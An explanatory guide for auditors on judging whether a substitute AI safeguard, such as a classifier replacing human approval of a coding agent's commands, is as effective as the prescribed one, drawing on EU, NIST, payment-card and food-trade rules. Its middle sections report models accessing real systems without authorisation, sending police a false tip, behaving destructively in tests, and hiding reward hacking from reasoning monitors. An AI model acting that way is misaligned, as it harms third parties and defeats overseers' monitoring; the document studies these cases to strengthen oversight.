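# How auditors can judge whether a different AI safeguard is equally effective

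## What an equivalence claim is and which AI rules allow one

An equivalence claim is a company's assertion that a safeguard it chose protects at least as well as the one named in a law, standard or contract. Auditors and regulators in older industries have ruled on such claims for decades. The practice is new in AI, and most of the AI rules that allow it date from 2024 or later.

Suppose a software company uses an AI model to write code and run commands on its engineers' machines. A contract with a customer requires a person to approve every risky action, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company, before the model takes it. Approving hundreds of commands a day is slow, so the company replaces the person with a classifier, a second model that reads each proposed command and allows or blocks it. An auditor must then judge whether the classifier is as effective as the person's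 approval. The section "Comparing two safeguards on the same cases" examines published test results from a developer that made this swap in a coding agent.

An agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages, as well as produce text. A safeguard, or control, is any measure that aims to prevent, detect or limit harm from an agent. The safeguard that the rule names is the prescribed control, here the human approval, and the classifier is the substitute. The control objective is the result that the prescribed control is meant to achieve. In the example, the objective is presumably to keep harmful commands from running, though the contract may not say so. Human approval may have served other purposes too, because it makes someone answerable for the action and gives the engineer a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. A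 classifier that stops just as many dangerous commands may do neither. An equivalence determination is the formal decision that the substitute protects at least as well as the prescribed control.

### Rules that name a means, a result or a process

Whether an auditor faces an equivalence claim depends on what the rule requires. Some rules require specific measures. A performance-based rule requires a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the company to run a process for identifying its own risks, choosing its own safeguards and documenting both.

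*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains all three kinds of rule. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to help developers of the most capable AI models comply with EU law. It specifies a means by calling for encryption of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) with at least 256-bit security. It specifies a result by asking for safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and listing possible measures only as examples. It specifies a process by requiring each developer to write a Safety and Security Framework, apply it, and reassess it at least every twelve months.

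Only the encryption rule allows an equivalence claim in the strict sense, because it is the only one that names a safeguard for the auditor to compare with. Under a performance-based rule, the auditor checks whether the result was achieved and doesn't need to consider what another safeguard would have achieved. Under a management-based rule, the auditor mostly checks that the company followed the process, but a company can follow it diligently and still end up with a poor safeguard.

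A clause that permits substitutes in effect turns a rule requiring a specific safeguard into a performance-based rule for any company that invokes it. The company gains the freedom to choose another safeguard, but the auditor's job becomes harder. For example, it is harder to check that a substitute for encryption keeps thieves out equally well than to check that a company encrypts its files.

### Companies that cannot comply and companies that prefer not to

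A company may depart from a prescribed control because it cannot comply as written, for example because an old system does not support the control. If the company offers something else to make up for the gap, security auditors call that a compensating control. Another company may be able to comply but prefer a different method. The payment-card industry has a separate procedure for each situation, which "How other sectors decide that a substitute is good enough" describes.

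An auditor assessing a claim of inability can check whether the obstacle is real and whether the replacement makes up for it, but a claim of preference depends entirely on the evidence of protection. The classifier looks like a preference, because the company could have people approve commands, although approval is slow and costs money. A rule that admits only compensating controls would therefore exclude the classifier before anyone had measured how well it works, unless the company could show that its agent acts too fast for any realistic number of approvers to keep up.

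EU law on general-purpose models has no such requirement. Recital 117 of the AI Act, in the text provided by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets providers use other means if codes and standards are unavailable or if "they choose not to rely on those".

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act states its requirements in broad terms and relies on technical standards for the detail. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this puts the burden of disproving compliance on public authorities. If the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission may write its own common specifications, which carry the same presumption.

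Under Article 41(5), whose official wording is on the European Commission's *Article 41* page, providers that do not comply with the common specifications "shall duly justify" that their technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". The article does not list acceptable evidence, prescribe a form for the justification or give a figure for a tolerable shortfall. The word "thereto" is open to interpretation, but it most naturally refers to the common specifications. That would mean a provider has to match the protection those specifications would have given, not just barely meet the Act's general requirement.

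On either reading, the provider may depart from the specification but must still meet the requirement behind it. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, the category to which most of its duties apply. Suppose a future common specification called for a person to approve each risky action of a high-risk agent. A provider might justify a classifier as another way of screening the actions, but even if the classifier had a perfect score, the provider would still have to show that people oversee the system in some effective way.

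The Commission appears not to have adopted any common specifications, so Article 41(5) has had nothing to apply to so far. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of the Act in July 2026, cites the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" among its reasons. An undated MLex news report, *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, also suggests that the Commission has not adopted any.

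The Commission cannot currently adopt common specifications for general-purpose models because it must first request a harmonised standard. It had not yet done so, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026. It requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023. The standards bodies then missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

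Article 41 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 41* page. Under the amending regulation, the high-risk requirements that a common specification would detail start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

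Two neighbouring provisions set different tests. One covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of these models who follow neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Those means must be adequate to meet the legal duty, but they need not match what the code would have achieved.

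The other is Article 2(13), a provision on equivalence between laws that the European Parliament and Council added in 2026. The Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements for a product if the law of that product's sector gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. To do this, it will have to make the kind of comparison that Article 41(5) requires of providers, but for whole bodies of law.

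### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice already allows a company to depart from a named safeguard. The Code is voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, and following it brings no presumption of conformity. But developers that sign it commit to its terms.

In the appendix on security, Samwald and colleagues name safeguards for each objective. For example, signatories are to put sandboxes, such as virtual machines, around their models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the developer's control. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory deviate from the named safeguards if it implements alternatives that "achieve the respective mitigation objectives". The measure lists organisational context and digital infrastructure only as examples of reasons for deviating, so a company need not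 prove that it was unable to use the named safeguards. Under Measure 7.3(3)(d), it must justify the deviation in its Model Report, the account of risks and safeguards that it gives to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

An auditor has more information here than under Article 41(5). Each control has a written objective, so the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct one. Measure 6.1 also requires the company to define a Security Goal stating which attackers it intends to withstand, and a tester can take the list of attackers from that goal.

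Many of the objectives are the "prevention" of something, but others are only the "reduction" of a risk by an unspecified amount. Under a literal reading, a replacement for the sandbox would achieve its objective if it made escape slightly less likely, even if the sandbox would have made escape far less likely. Measure 6.2 does not include a comparison with the sandbox, so an auditor who wants equivalence has to add one.

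The measure is also limited to security mitigations, which protect the model and its infrastructure from theft and from unauthorised access or release. Model behaviour falls under Measure 5.1, which requires signatories to adopt "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples. These include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but not human approval of each action. A developer that replaces human approval with a classifier therefore hasn't deviated from the Code and doesn't have to justify the change under Measure 7.3(3)(d).

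The developer must still describe to the AI Office its safety mitigations, how they satisfy Measure 5.1, and their limitations. Samwald and colleagues list the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk, so removing the approver may also affect the developer's risk assessment. Safety and security are harder to separate when an agent works inside the developer's own systems. The appendix treats such a model as a possible insider threat, and a signatory that used a classifier instead of a sandbox would have to justify the choice.

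Recital (f) reaches wider, to safety and security alike. In it, signatories recognise that "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" merit consideration for wider adoption if the alternative is also more efficient. For an auditor this is encouragement without a procedure. It names nobody to decide whether outcomes are equal and describes no way of showing it. (A more detailed rule for treating one whole model as similarly safe to another comes up in "How weaker substitutes come to be accepted".)

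### NIST's overlays and the AIUC-1 standard

The nearest official text in the United States is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is preparing "overlays" of it for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay customises the catalogue for one type of system. Its writers select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in parameters.

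In October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, to comply with an executive order on federal terminology. It did not release an agent overlay with the new name. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists single agents and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, and the only available outline, from January 2026, covers predictive AI.

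Until the overlays appear, an auditor of an agent has to rely on the general catalogue, SP 800-53. It defines compensating controls as controls that an organisation uses in place of baseline controls and that give equivalent or comparable protection. In the companion volume on baselines, SP 800-53B, NIST asks the organisation to explain how the replacement provides equivalent capability and why it could not use the baseline control, and then to accept the remaining risk. This rule is for companies that cannot comply with the baseline, and a company using the classifier would struggle to show that it is one of them.

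AIUC-1, a private certification standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers AI agents directly. Its requirements can specify a process, a result or a means. In the version that LatticeFlow AI publishes, "Conduct pre-deployment testing" specifies a process and "Prevent harmful outputs" specifies a result. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement for a specific means, an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. A company can already use a classifier to prevent harmful outputs, because that requirement specifies only the result. It would be proposing a substitute if it wanted a second model, instead of a person, to review the flagged outputs.

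*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm authorized to assess against the standard, describes the certification in four steps: finding gaps, closing them, testing the agent against realistic attacks, and an independent audit of the evidence. The steps do not include a ruling on substitute safeguards. Before the audit starts, a company that hopes to offer a substitute would do well to settle with its assessor whether the text of the standard allows it.

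### A duty without a method

None of these texts gives an auditor a method for judging equivalence. Article 41(5) and Measures 6.2 and 7.3(3)(d) require a justification, and NIST requires an explanation. The texts also set different tests, which can give different results for the same safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human approvers stop 80 of every 100 dangerous commands and a classifier stops 75. If the test is "at least equivalent", the classifier fails unless the auditor considers a five-point gap too small to matter, and Article 41(5) gives no basis for choosing that margin. If the test is whether the safeguard reduces a risk, the classifier passes easily. If the test is adequacy, the human approvers' result is irrelevant, and the auditor must judge whether stopping 75 satisfies the legal duty. If the test is "comparable", the classifier could pass or fail.

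Parts of a method exist. For safety mitigations that a developer's risk decision depends on, Samwald and colleagues require tests that consider how far the mitigation works as planned, how far anyone has circumvented or disabled it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. In a document for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests an evidence package for high-risk uses that includes the agent's permissions, its tools and the points where a human must approve its actions. An auditor can at least use such a package to establish what the company removed. But both lists are for examining the safeguards a company has in place, and an equivalence claim also needs a figure for how well the prescribed control works. A company lacks that figure if, for example, it never measured how often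 its human approvers caught a dangerous command.

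## Why the results of an agent safeguard are hard to measure

An auditor can settle a claim that two safeguards are equally effective only if someone can measure their results. Regulators faced this problem long before AI. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a 2002 discussion at Harvard University among government officials, economists, engineers, lawyers and political scientists about rules that set a required result but leave open how to achieve it. It reports that such rules depend on an agency's ability to "specify, measure, and monitor performance". All three are easy for a factory chimney, because the regulator can set a limit on emissions and an instrument in the chimney can measure them for as long as the factory runs.

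Workshop participants also discussed equivalency clauses, which let a firm opt out of a required design if it can show that an alternative performs comparably. Several participants called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf" because nobody may know how well the required measure performs. Human approval of an agent's commands could easily be such a measure.

Regulators have to rely on predictions when nobody can observe performance directly, as with rare disasters such as nuclear accidents and tanker spills. One participant worried that this invites "legitimate self-delusion", in which even an honest firm presents or interprets its models and data in a way that favors its own approach, although a disinterested examiner would find problems. A developer faces the same temptation when it builds a classifier, writes the test cases and decides which answers count as correct.

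Several participants thought performance standards were probably preferable to design standards in most situations, but Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched for a systematic study comparing the two and found none. Fourteen years later, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) still described the case for performance standards as "largely theoretical and conjectural". AI auditors can therefore take procedures and cautionary cases from older industries, but little proof that equivalence clauses work.

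### How agent safeguards compare with other regulated things

Coglianese argues that performance-based rules differ so much that one rule's success is weak evidence that another will succeed. The differences that matter most here are how specific the required outcome is, how close that outcome is to the regulator's real goal, how performance is determined, and who has to prove compliance.

Specific rules are easier to check than loose ones. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead contrast a railway rule that plants beside the track must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility with a rule that they must stay at least three feet away. An inspector can check the second with a tape measure. AI rules mostly resemble the first, with words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust". An auditor can make them more specific, for instance by asking whether a classifier stops 95% of commands that would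 delete files outside the project folder. But a very specific outcome can amount to requiring a particular design. The Mercatus Center quotes a US court that observed, in a 1988 case against General Motors, that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. Similarly, if the required outcome is that "a person has considered each command", no classifier can achieve it.

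A measure is closer to the goal when fewer steps separate it from the harm. Preventing injuries in air crashes is a goal, and having enough engine power to climb quickly contributes to it. For the coding agent, the goal is presumably that nobody loses files or data. The classifier's catch rate, the share of dangerous commands it stops, is a step away from that goal, and its score on a public test is further away. To set a sensible limit on a distant measure, a regulator has to know how changes in it affect the harm. Participants in the workshop noted that this relationship is sometimes poorly understood even for pollution and health. For agents, there is no established way to estimate how many more records would leak if the catch rate fell by five points.

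Evidence of performance can come from measurement, as with the chimney, or from prediction, as with a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. Evidence on agents usually combines the two, because developers measure what happens in staged tests and use the results to predict what will happen at work. The prediction can go out of date, since a company may replace the model behind its agent several times during one contract. Fire engineers face the same problem when a building changes use after its sprinklers are installed.

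The burden of proof matters more when there is little evidence. When 40 test cases cannot show whether the classifier is better or worse than human approvers, the company loses if it must prove equivalence and wins if the regulator must disprove it. Article 41(5) of the EU AI Act puts the burden on the provider.

### The case for outcome rules and the case for management rules

Some legal scholars want AI rules to specify outcomes anyway. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that under such a rule "the only judgment needed" is whether somebody achieved the outcome, and the test is the same for an AI decision as for a human one. A standard such as "reasonable care" is much harder to apply to an AI, because judges assess a person's care against what they expect of other people, and they have no such expectation for a machine. This argument is attractive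 for the coding agent because the auditor would only have to decide whether fewer harmful commands ran, not whether a classifier can take care in the way an approver does.

Results are hard to measure because most human activities have no generally agreed performance metrics, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* acknowledges. The analysis of medical scans is an exception. Where such metrics are missing, the paper proposes that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. That standard is reasonable, but applying it still requires someone to measure human performance.

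Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer management-based rules, which require a company to find and control its own risks. They compare these rules to a leash, which protects other people only while someone holds it, and contrast them with a fixed roadside barrier. The Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025) explains their argument that AI is too varied for fixed barriers. They don't propose leaving companies alone, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that their approach needs capable regulators and continuing scrutiny.

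This view seems the more realistic one for AI as a whole, but it does not help much with an equivalence claim. Good management makes a company more likely to notice when its classifier fails, but it cannot show that the classifier stops as much as the human approvers did. An auditor who accepts the company's process as proof of equivalence has switched to a different kind of rule, even though nobody decided to make that change.

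According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 15 of the AI Act deals with performance indirectly, "through a set of proxy metrics", and does not explicitly require an agent to carry out tasks as people expect. Accuracy and consistency are particularly awkward measures for agents. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent, and one that allows every command may be 99.9% accurate if only one in a thousand is dangerous.

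### What road safety has and agents lack

Road safety has an outcome metric, the number of crashes, injuries or deaths per mile driven. It works for both human and computer drivers, so Waymo, a driverless taxi company, can publish its crash rates per million miles beside estimates for human drivers. The comparison needs care, because city miles differ from motorway miles and people don't report every minor bump. Still, a serious crash leaves a damaged car, and usually a police report or an insurance claim.

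There is no agreed unit for measuring an agent's risk, as there is for cars with miles driven. An analyst could count commands, completed tasks, hours of work or users, and the choice changes the apparent risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single task. If each task took 200 completions, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 2% of tasks contained such an event.

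Dividing the number of failures by a very large number of runs can also conceal where the risk lies. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 records. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and there were four known incidents. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, whereas four in 141,000 would be about one in 35,000. Neither is a useful failure rate. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave a model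 no comparable opportunity.

Incidents may also go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real, unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic published its account on 9 October, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

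Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that police told reporters the tip had been flagged as spam and never reached investigators. The tip wasted almost no police time, but that was because of a spam filter rather than any Anthropic safeguard. A count of incidents would have missed this case for more than two months, and a count of outcomes might have missed it permanently.

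It is unclear which safeguard failed. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it from filling in and sending forms. Someone who reads "destructive" narrowly could say the model broke no instruction. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", which suggests it did not yet know how much the monitoring missed.

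Under-reporting also distorts comparisons. Anthropic found the incidents it knows about because it searched its logs, and a company that never searches will have a cleaner record. If a company installs better logging along with a new classifier, reported incidents may rise even if the classifier stops more dangerous commands than the human approvers did. An auditor who compares incident counts before and after the change should first check whether the company looked equally hard for incidents in both periods.

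Different harms are also hard to add up, because a false tip, a malicious software package, a deleted folder and a leaked customer list have no common unit. If approvers miss ten deletions of recoverable files and a classifier misses one leak of medical records, the classifier has fewer misses but probably the worse result. The auditor can assign weights to the harms, but the weights are a judgement about what matters, and it is best to choose them before seeing the results.

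Counting only one kind of failure also causes problems. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese describes how manufacturers met early US rules on child-resistant medicine containers with containers that adults also struggled to open. Some adults got frustrated and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A classifier that stops nearly every dangerous command could fail in a similar way if it also blocks hundreds of harmless ones, because engineers will look for a way to turn it off.

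### How many clean trials a rare event needs

Severe events create a further difficulty, which is purely statistical. Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of ending in a harmful event, and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no harmful event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, an auditor can ask how large *p* could be before a run that clean would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is the value that solves

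(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

To show that a harmful event happens less often than once in 100,000 trials, a company needs about 300,000 trials in which it never happens. If it happens once, the company needs about 474,000 trials in total. Running 300 trials without the event only rules out rates above 1%.

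Road safety has the same problem with deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need to drive more than 200 million miles without a death to show a lower rate from that record alone. A large fleet can eventually drive that far. The company can also learn from the many minor crashes along the way, since researchers know something about how these relate to serious ones.

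A clean log is even weaker evidence about a safeguard than about the whole system. If one in every 10,000 of the coding agent's commands is dangerous, a log of 300,000 commands would contain about 30 dangerous ones. If none of them caused harm, the rate of harm is below 1 in 100,000 commands by the rule of three, but the classifier has been tested on only about 30 dangerous commands. Even if it stopped all of them, its miss rate, the share of dangerous commands it lets through, could still be as high as about 10%. And if the agent proposed nothing dangerous, the log would be clean even without a classifier.

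For this reason, testers write dangerous cases on purpose. If a classifier stops 300 out of 300, its miss rate on cases of that type is probably below 1%. The cases have to differ from one another, though. Running the same 300 cases a thousand times each mostly shows whether the classifier is consistent, because the repeats are not independent trials. *Beyond accuracy* draws on earlier work on measurement to separate consistency from validity, which is whether a measure captures what it should. Showing that one safeguard is as good as another requires more than a clean run. It requires a non-inferiority test, a statistical comparison explained in "Comparing two safeguards on the same cases".

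### Evidence at different distances from harm

No single measure is enough, so an auditor has to combine several. The table orders them by how far they are from actual harm, using the coding agent's classifier as an example.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Files lost after the classifier allowed a command | Few events, and only those that someone noticed |
| Behaviour in real use | Experts review a random sample of allowed commands | Reviewers must judge what would have caused harm, and dangerous commands are rare |
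| Behaviour in tests | The share of staged dangerous commands that the classifier blocks | Staged cases may not resemble real ones |
| Design documents | A description of which commands the classifier receives | The system may not work as described |

These kinds of evidence are ordered by how close they are to harm, not by how useful they are. One confirmed incident can prove that a safeguard failed, but the absence of recorded incidents proves very little. Design documents are furthest from harm, yet they can at least disprove a claim. If they show that the classifier receives only a script's name and not its contents, the auditor knows without any test that it cannot recognise a harmful script with an innocent name. A human approver could have opened the file, though a busy one might not have.

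The largest gap is between tests and real use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, which behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of staged coding tests where the testers had supplied the beginning of the model's output. The monitoring figures mentioned earlier were below 0.01%. The two sets of figures measure different behaviours in different units, so their ratio would be meaningless. But they show why a failure rate from a test designed to provoke failure cannot be used as the rate in real use. Such a test is useful for comparing two safeguards on the same provocation.

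Developers cite this gap in their own defence, sometimes with good reason. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in its cybersecurity tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out an attack. That is plausible, but it is a prediction by a company with an interest in the answer. In one reconstruction, Anthropic changed the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Tests can also understate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The section "Testing against attackers and against models that recognise tests" discusses this problem.

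*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that regulators should not rely on scores from standard tests at all, because it is known to be hard to generalise from tested cases to new ones. Regulators should instead sort uses into high-risk and low-risk, and keep human intervention in the high-risk ones. On that view, no test result could justify replacing the human approver of a high-risk agent. The concern about generalisation is sound, but the proposal assumes that the human intervention works. A company that has never tested its approvers has no better evidence for them than for the classifier. If it tests both on the same cases, the doubt about generalisation at least applies to both.

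### A proxy that improved while behaviour got worse

A distant measure is most misleading when someone has been trying to improve it. For example, AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning too. Google analysed the run, which was not part of any model it released, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

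Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone using those words as a proxy for shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved a great deal. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall.

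The result comes from one small run, and features that "go with" hacking are only a proxy for it, though a closer one than the model's choice of words. If both measures are about right, silent hacks became roughly four times as common while the most visible indicator fell by more than half. This could happen without anyone at Google intending it. Companies can also exploit a measure deliberately, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests (discussed in "How weaker substitutes come to be accepted").

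The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Suppose the company reports that its classifier blocked 200 commands in January and 80 in June. The agent may have become safer. If the company used the classifier's decisions in training, the agent may instead have learned to write dangerous commands in a form that the classifier allows. Or the classifier may have got worse. An auditor cannot distinguish between these explanations from the number of blocked commands, but can do so by reviewing a random sample of the allowed commands. The auditor should therefore ask which measures the company has used to train or tune the agent, and rely more on those it has not.

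## How other sectors decide that a substitute is good enough

Regulators in older industries seldom wait to count injuries before they accept a substitute. They compare something closer to hand, such as the number of bacteria that survive a treatment or the amount of gas that a computer model expects to leak. They also have procedures that settle who must prove what to whom. Payment cards, food trade, aircraft design and methane leaks each have a procedure that deals with a difficulty an auditor of the coding agent's classifier will run into. (Medical devices and building cladding, where equivalence rulings have a worse record, come up in "How weaker substitutes come to be accepted".)

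### Payment cards: a written objective and new tests

Companies that handle card payments follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, published by the PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body that the big card companies founded. The standard offers two ways to meet most requirements. In the defined approach, the company does what the requirement says, and an assessor follows the test steps printed beside it. In the customized approach, the company meets the requirement's stated objective in another way.

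Under requirement 8.2.8, which WithPCI reproduces, anyone whose session has been idle for more than 15 minutes must log in again. The objective is that "A user session cannot be used except by the authorized user", with no mention of minutes or passwords. A call centre whose staff keep getting locked out during long calls might want to replace the timeout with software that continually compares the speaker's voice with the employee's stored voiceprint.

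Before the assessor arrives, the call centre must fill in a controls matrix, which describes the substitute and records what the company tested, when, how and with what result. It must also write a targeted risk analysis for this control, get senior management to approve the evidence, and repeat the analysis at least every 12 months. The Council provides a sample template for the analysis, in which the call centre explains what "mischief" the original requirement prevents and whether the substitute changes the likelihood or impact of that mischief. The call centre must also keep collecting evidence that the voice check works.

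After reading all this, the assessor devises new tests, because the printed ones apply only to the timeout. They might play a recording of the employee, bring in a colleague with a similar voice, or sit down at an empty desk and type without speaking. The silent test could be the most revealing. With the timeout, an intruder has up to 15 minutes to reach an unattended session before it locks. A voice check might take only seconds to catch an intruder who speaks, but it might never catch one who stays quiet.

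Neither control fully achieves the objective as worded, so an assessor can't use the wording alone to decide whether the voice check is good enough. The standard also says that customized controls should "meet or exceed the security provided by the requirement", so the assessor can compare the voice check with the security that the requirement provides. Measure 6.2 of the EU Code of Practice gives no such basis for comparison.

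An assessor who helped design or build a customized control may not write its tests or assess it. *More Flexibility, More Security* (2026), by usd, a security firm that carries out these audits, describes a real case. The client wanted another way to meet requirement 3.4.2, which requires technical controls that stop staff from copying card numbers over remote connections without explicit authorisation. The client controlled remote access through "defined approval processes", so it relied more on approval, whereas the software company with the coding agent wants to rely on it less. usd's auditors read the controls matrix, the risk analysis and evidence such as penetration-test reports, then wrote tests and evaluated each control.

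usd explains that such a project needs two assessors, one to advise the client and another to carry out the audit. Both seem to have come from usd. That separates the auditor from the design, but not from an employer that presumably wants to keep the client. usd does not report the test results either, so outsiders cannot tell how well the substitute performed. It also suggests machine learning as a customized control for spotting security incidents, and says that this detects threats faster and more accurately than conventional systems. An assessor would have to test that claim for the particular company.

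Not every company can use this route. PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0* says it is meant for "risk-mature" organisations, which have, for example, formally approved risk practices and staff trained to carry out complex risk analyses. A company that assesses itself is not eligible unless it brings in a qualified assessor, and some requirements have no customized option.

A company that cannot comply may use a compensating control instead, but only if it documents a legitimate technical or business constraint. The PCI Security Standards Council warns in its slides that business convenience "is not a 'constraint'" and that poor planning is no excuse. Suppose an old server cannot support multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The company could cut the server off from the rest of the network and allow connections only through a jump host,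 a closely guarded intermediate computer that does support multi-factor login and requires it.

The assessor must then check that the arrangement gives a "similar level of defense", deals with any risk that the missing control adds, and goes "above and beyond" what the standard already requires for that server. In the standard's example, passwords travel unencrypted. Complex passwords and lockouts after failed attempts cannot compensate, because they don't stop anyone intercepting a password and the standard already requires them. An auditor of the coding agent can apply the same rule against double counting. If the contract already requires activity logs, the company should get no credit for offering them in place of the human approver.

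On paper, "similar" is a slightly lower standard than "meet or exceed", perhaps because a company with a real constraint has fewer options. Compensating controls must also be validated again at every annual assessment, and a company cannot use them to make up for a task it missed in the past.

In June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council published guidance on compensating and customized controls, with completed examples of the forms. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026), a consultancy's summary, notes that the guidance adds no requirements. A company may use a compensating control on one system and a customized control on another for the same requirement, if it documents each separately. The documents also have to make sense without unwritten background knowledge. Otherwise the assessor may be unable to confirm that even a good control works.

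The main gap in this procedure is that it has no numerical threshold. Two competent assessors could write tests of very different difficulty for the same voice check and reach opposite findings. The rules keep the tester independent, but they don't ensure that different testers apply "meet or exceed" in the same way.

### Food: the importing country states the yardstick

Countries that import food face a similar problem when an exporting country's safety rules differ from their own. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, requires an importing country to accept different measures if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importing country's chosen level of protection. The exporting country must also give the importing country reasonable access for inspection and testing on request.

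The *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003), from the United Nations' food-standards programme, Codex Alimentarius, set out how countries decide whether a substitute food-safety measure is good enough. The exporting country first identifies the measure it wants to replace and asks what it is for. The importing country replies with an "objective basis of comparison". This can cover the risk that the measure addresses, how the measure achieves the desired protection, the science behind it and, where appropriate, the level of control over the hazard. The exporting country submits its evidence on that basis, and the importing country reviews it, decides, and gives reasons if it refuses.

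Suppose a country requires heat treatment of apple juice, with the stated purpose of cutting harmful *E. coli* bacteria by a factor of 100,000. An exporter uses ultraviolet light instead. Its laboratory adds a known number of bacteria to the juice, treats it and counts the survivors. If one in 100,000 survives, the two treatments are equally effective for that purpose. If one in 10,000 survives, ten times as many bacteria get through, even though the percentage killed only falls from 99.999% to 99.99%. Similarly, if a classifier's catch rate falls from 99% to 98%, it misses twice as many dangerous commands.

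The most useful idea here for AI is that whoever sets a rule must also state how substitutes will be measured. For the coding agent, that is the customer whose contract requires human approval. If the customer never says what the approval is for, the company can choose the measure on which its classifier looks best, such as accidental deletions, and leave out data leaks. Asking the customer might also show that it wanted a particular person to be answerable for each action, in which case the company would not need to measure catch rates.

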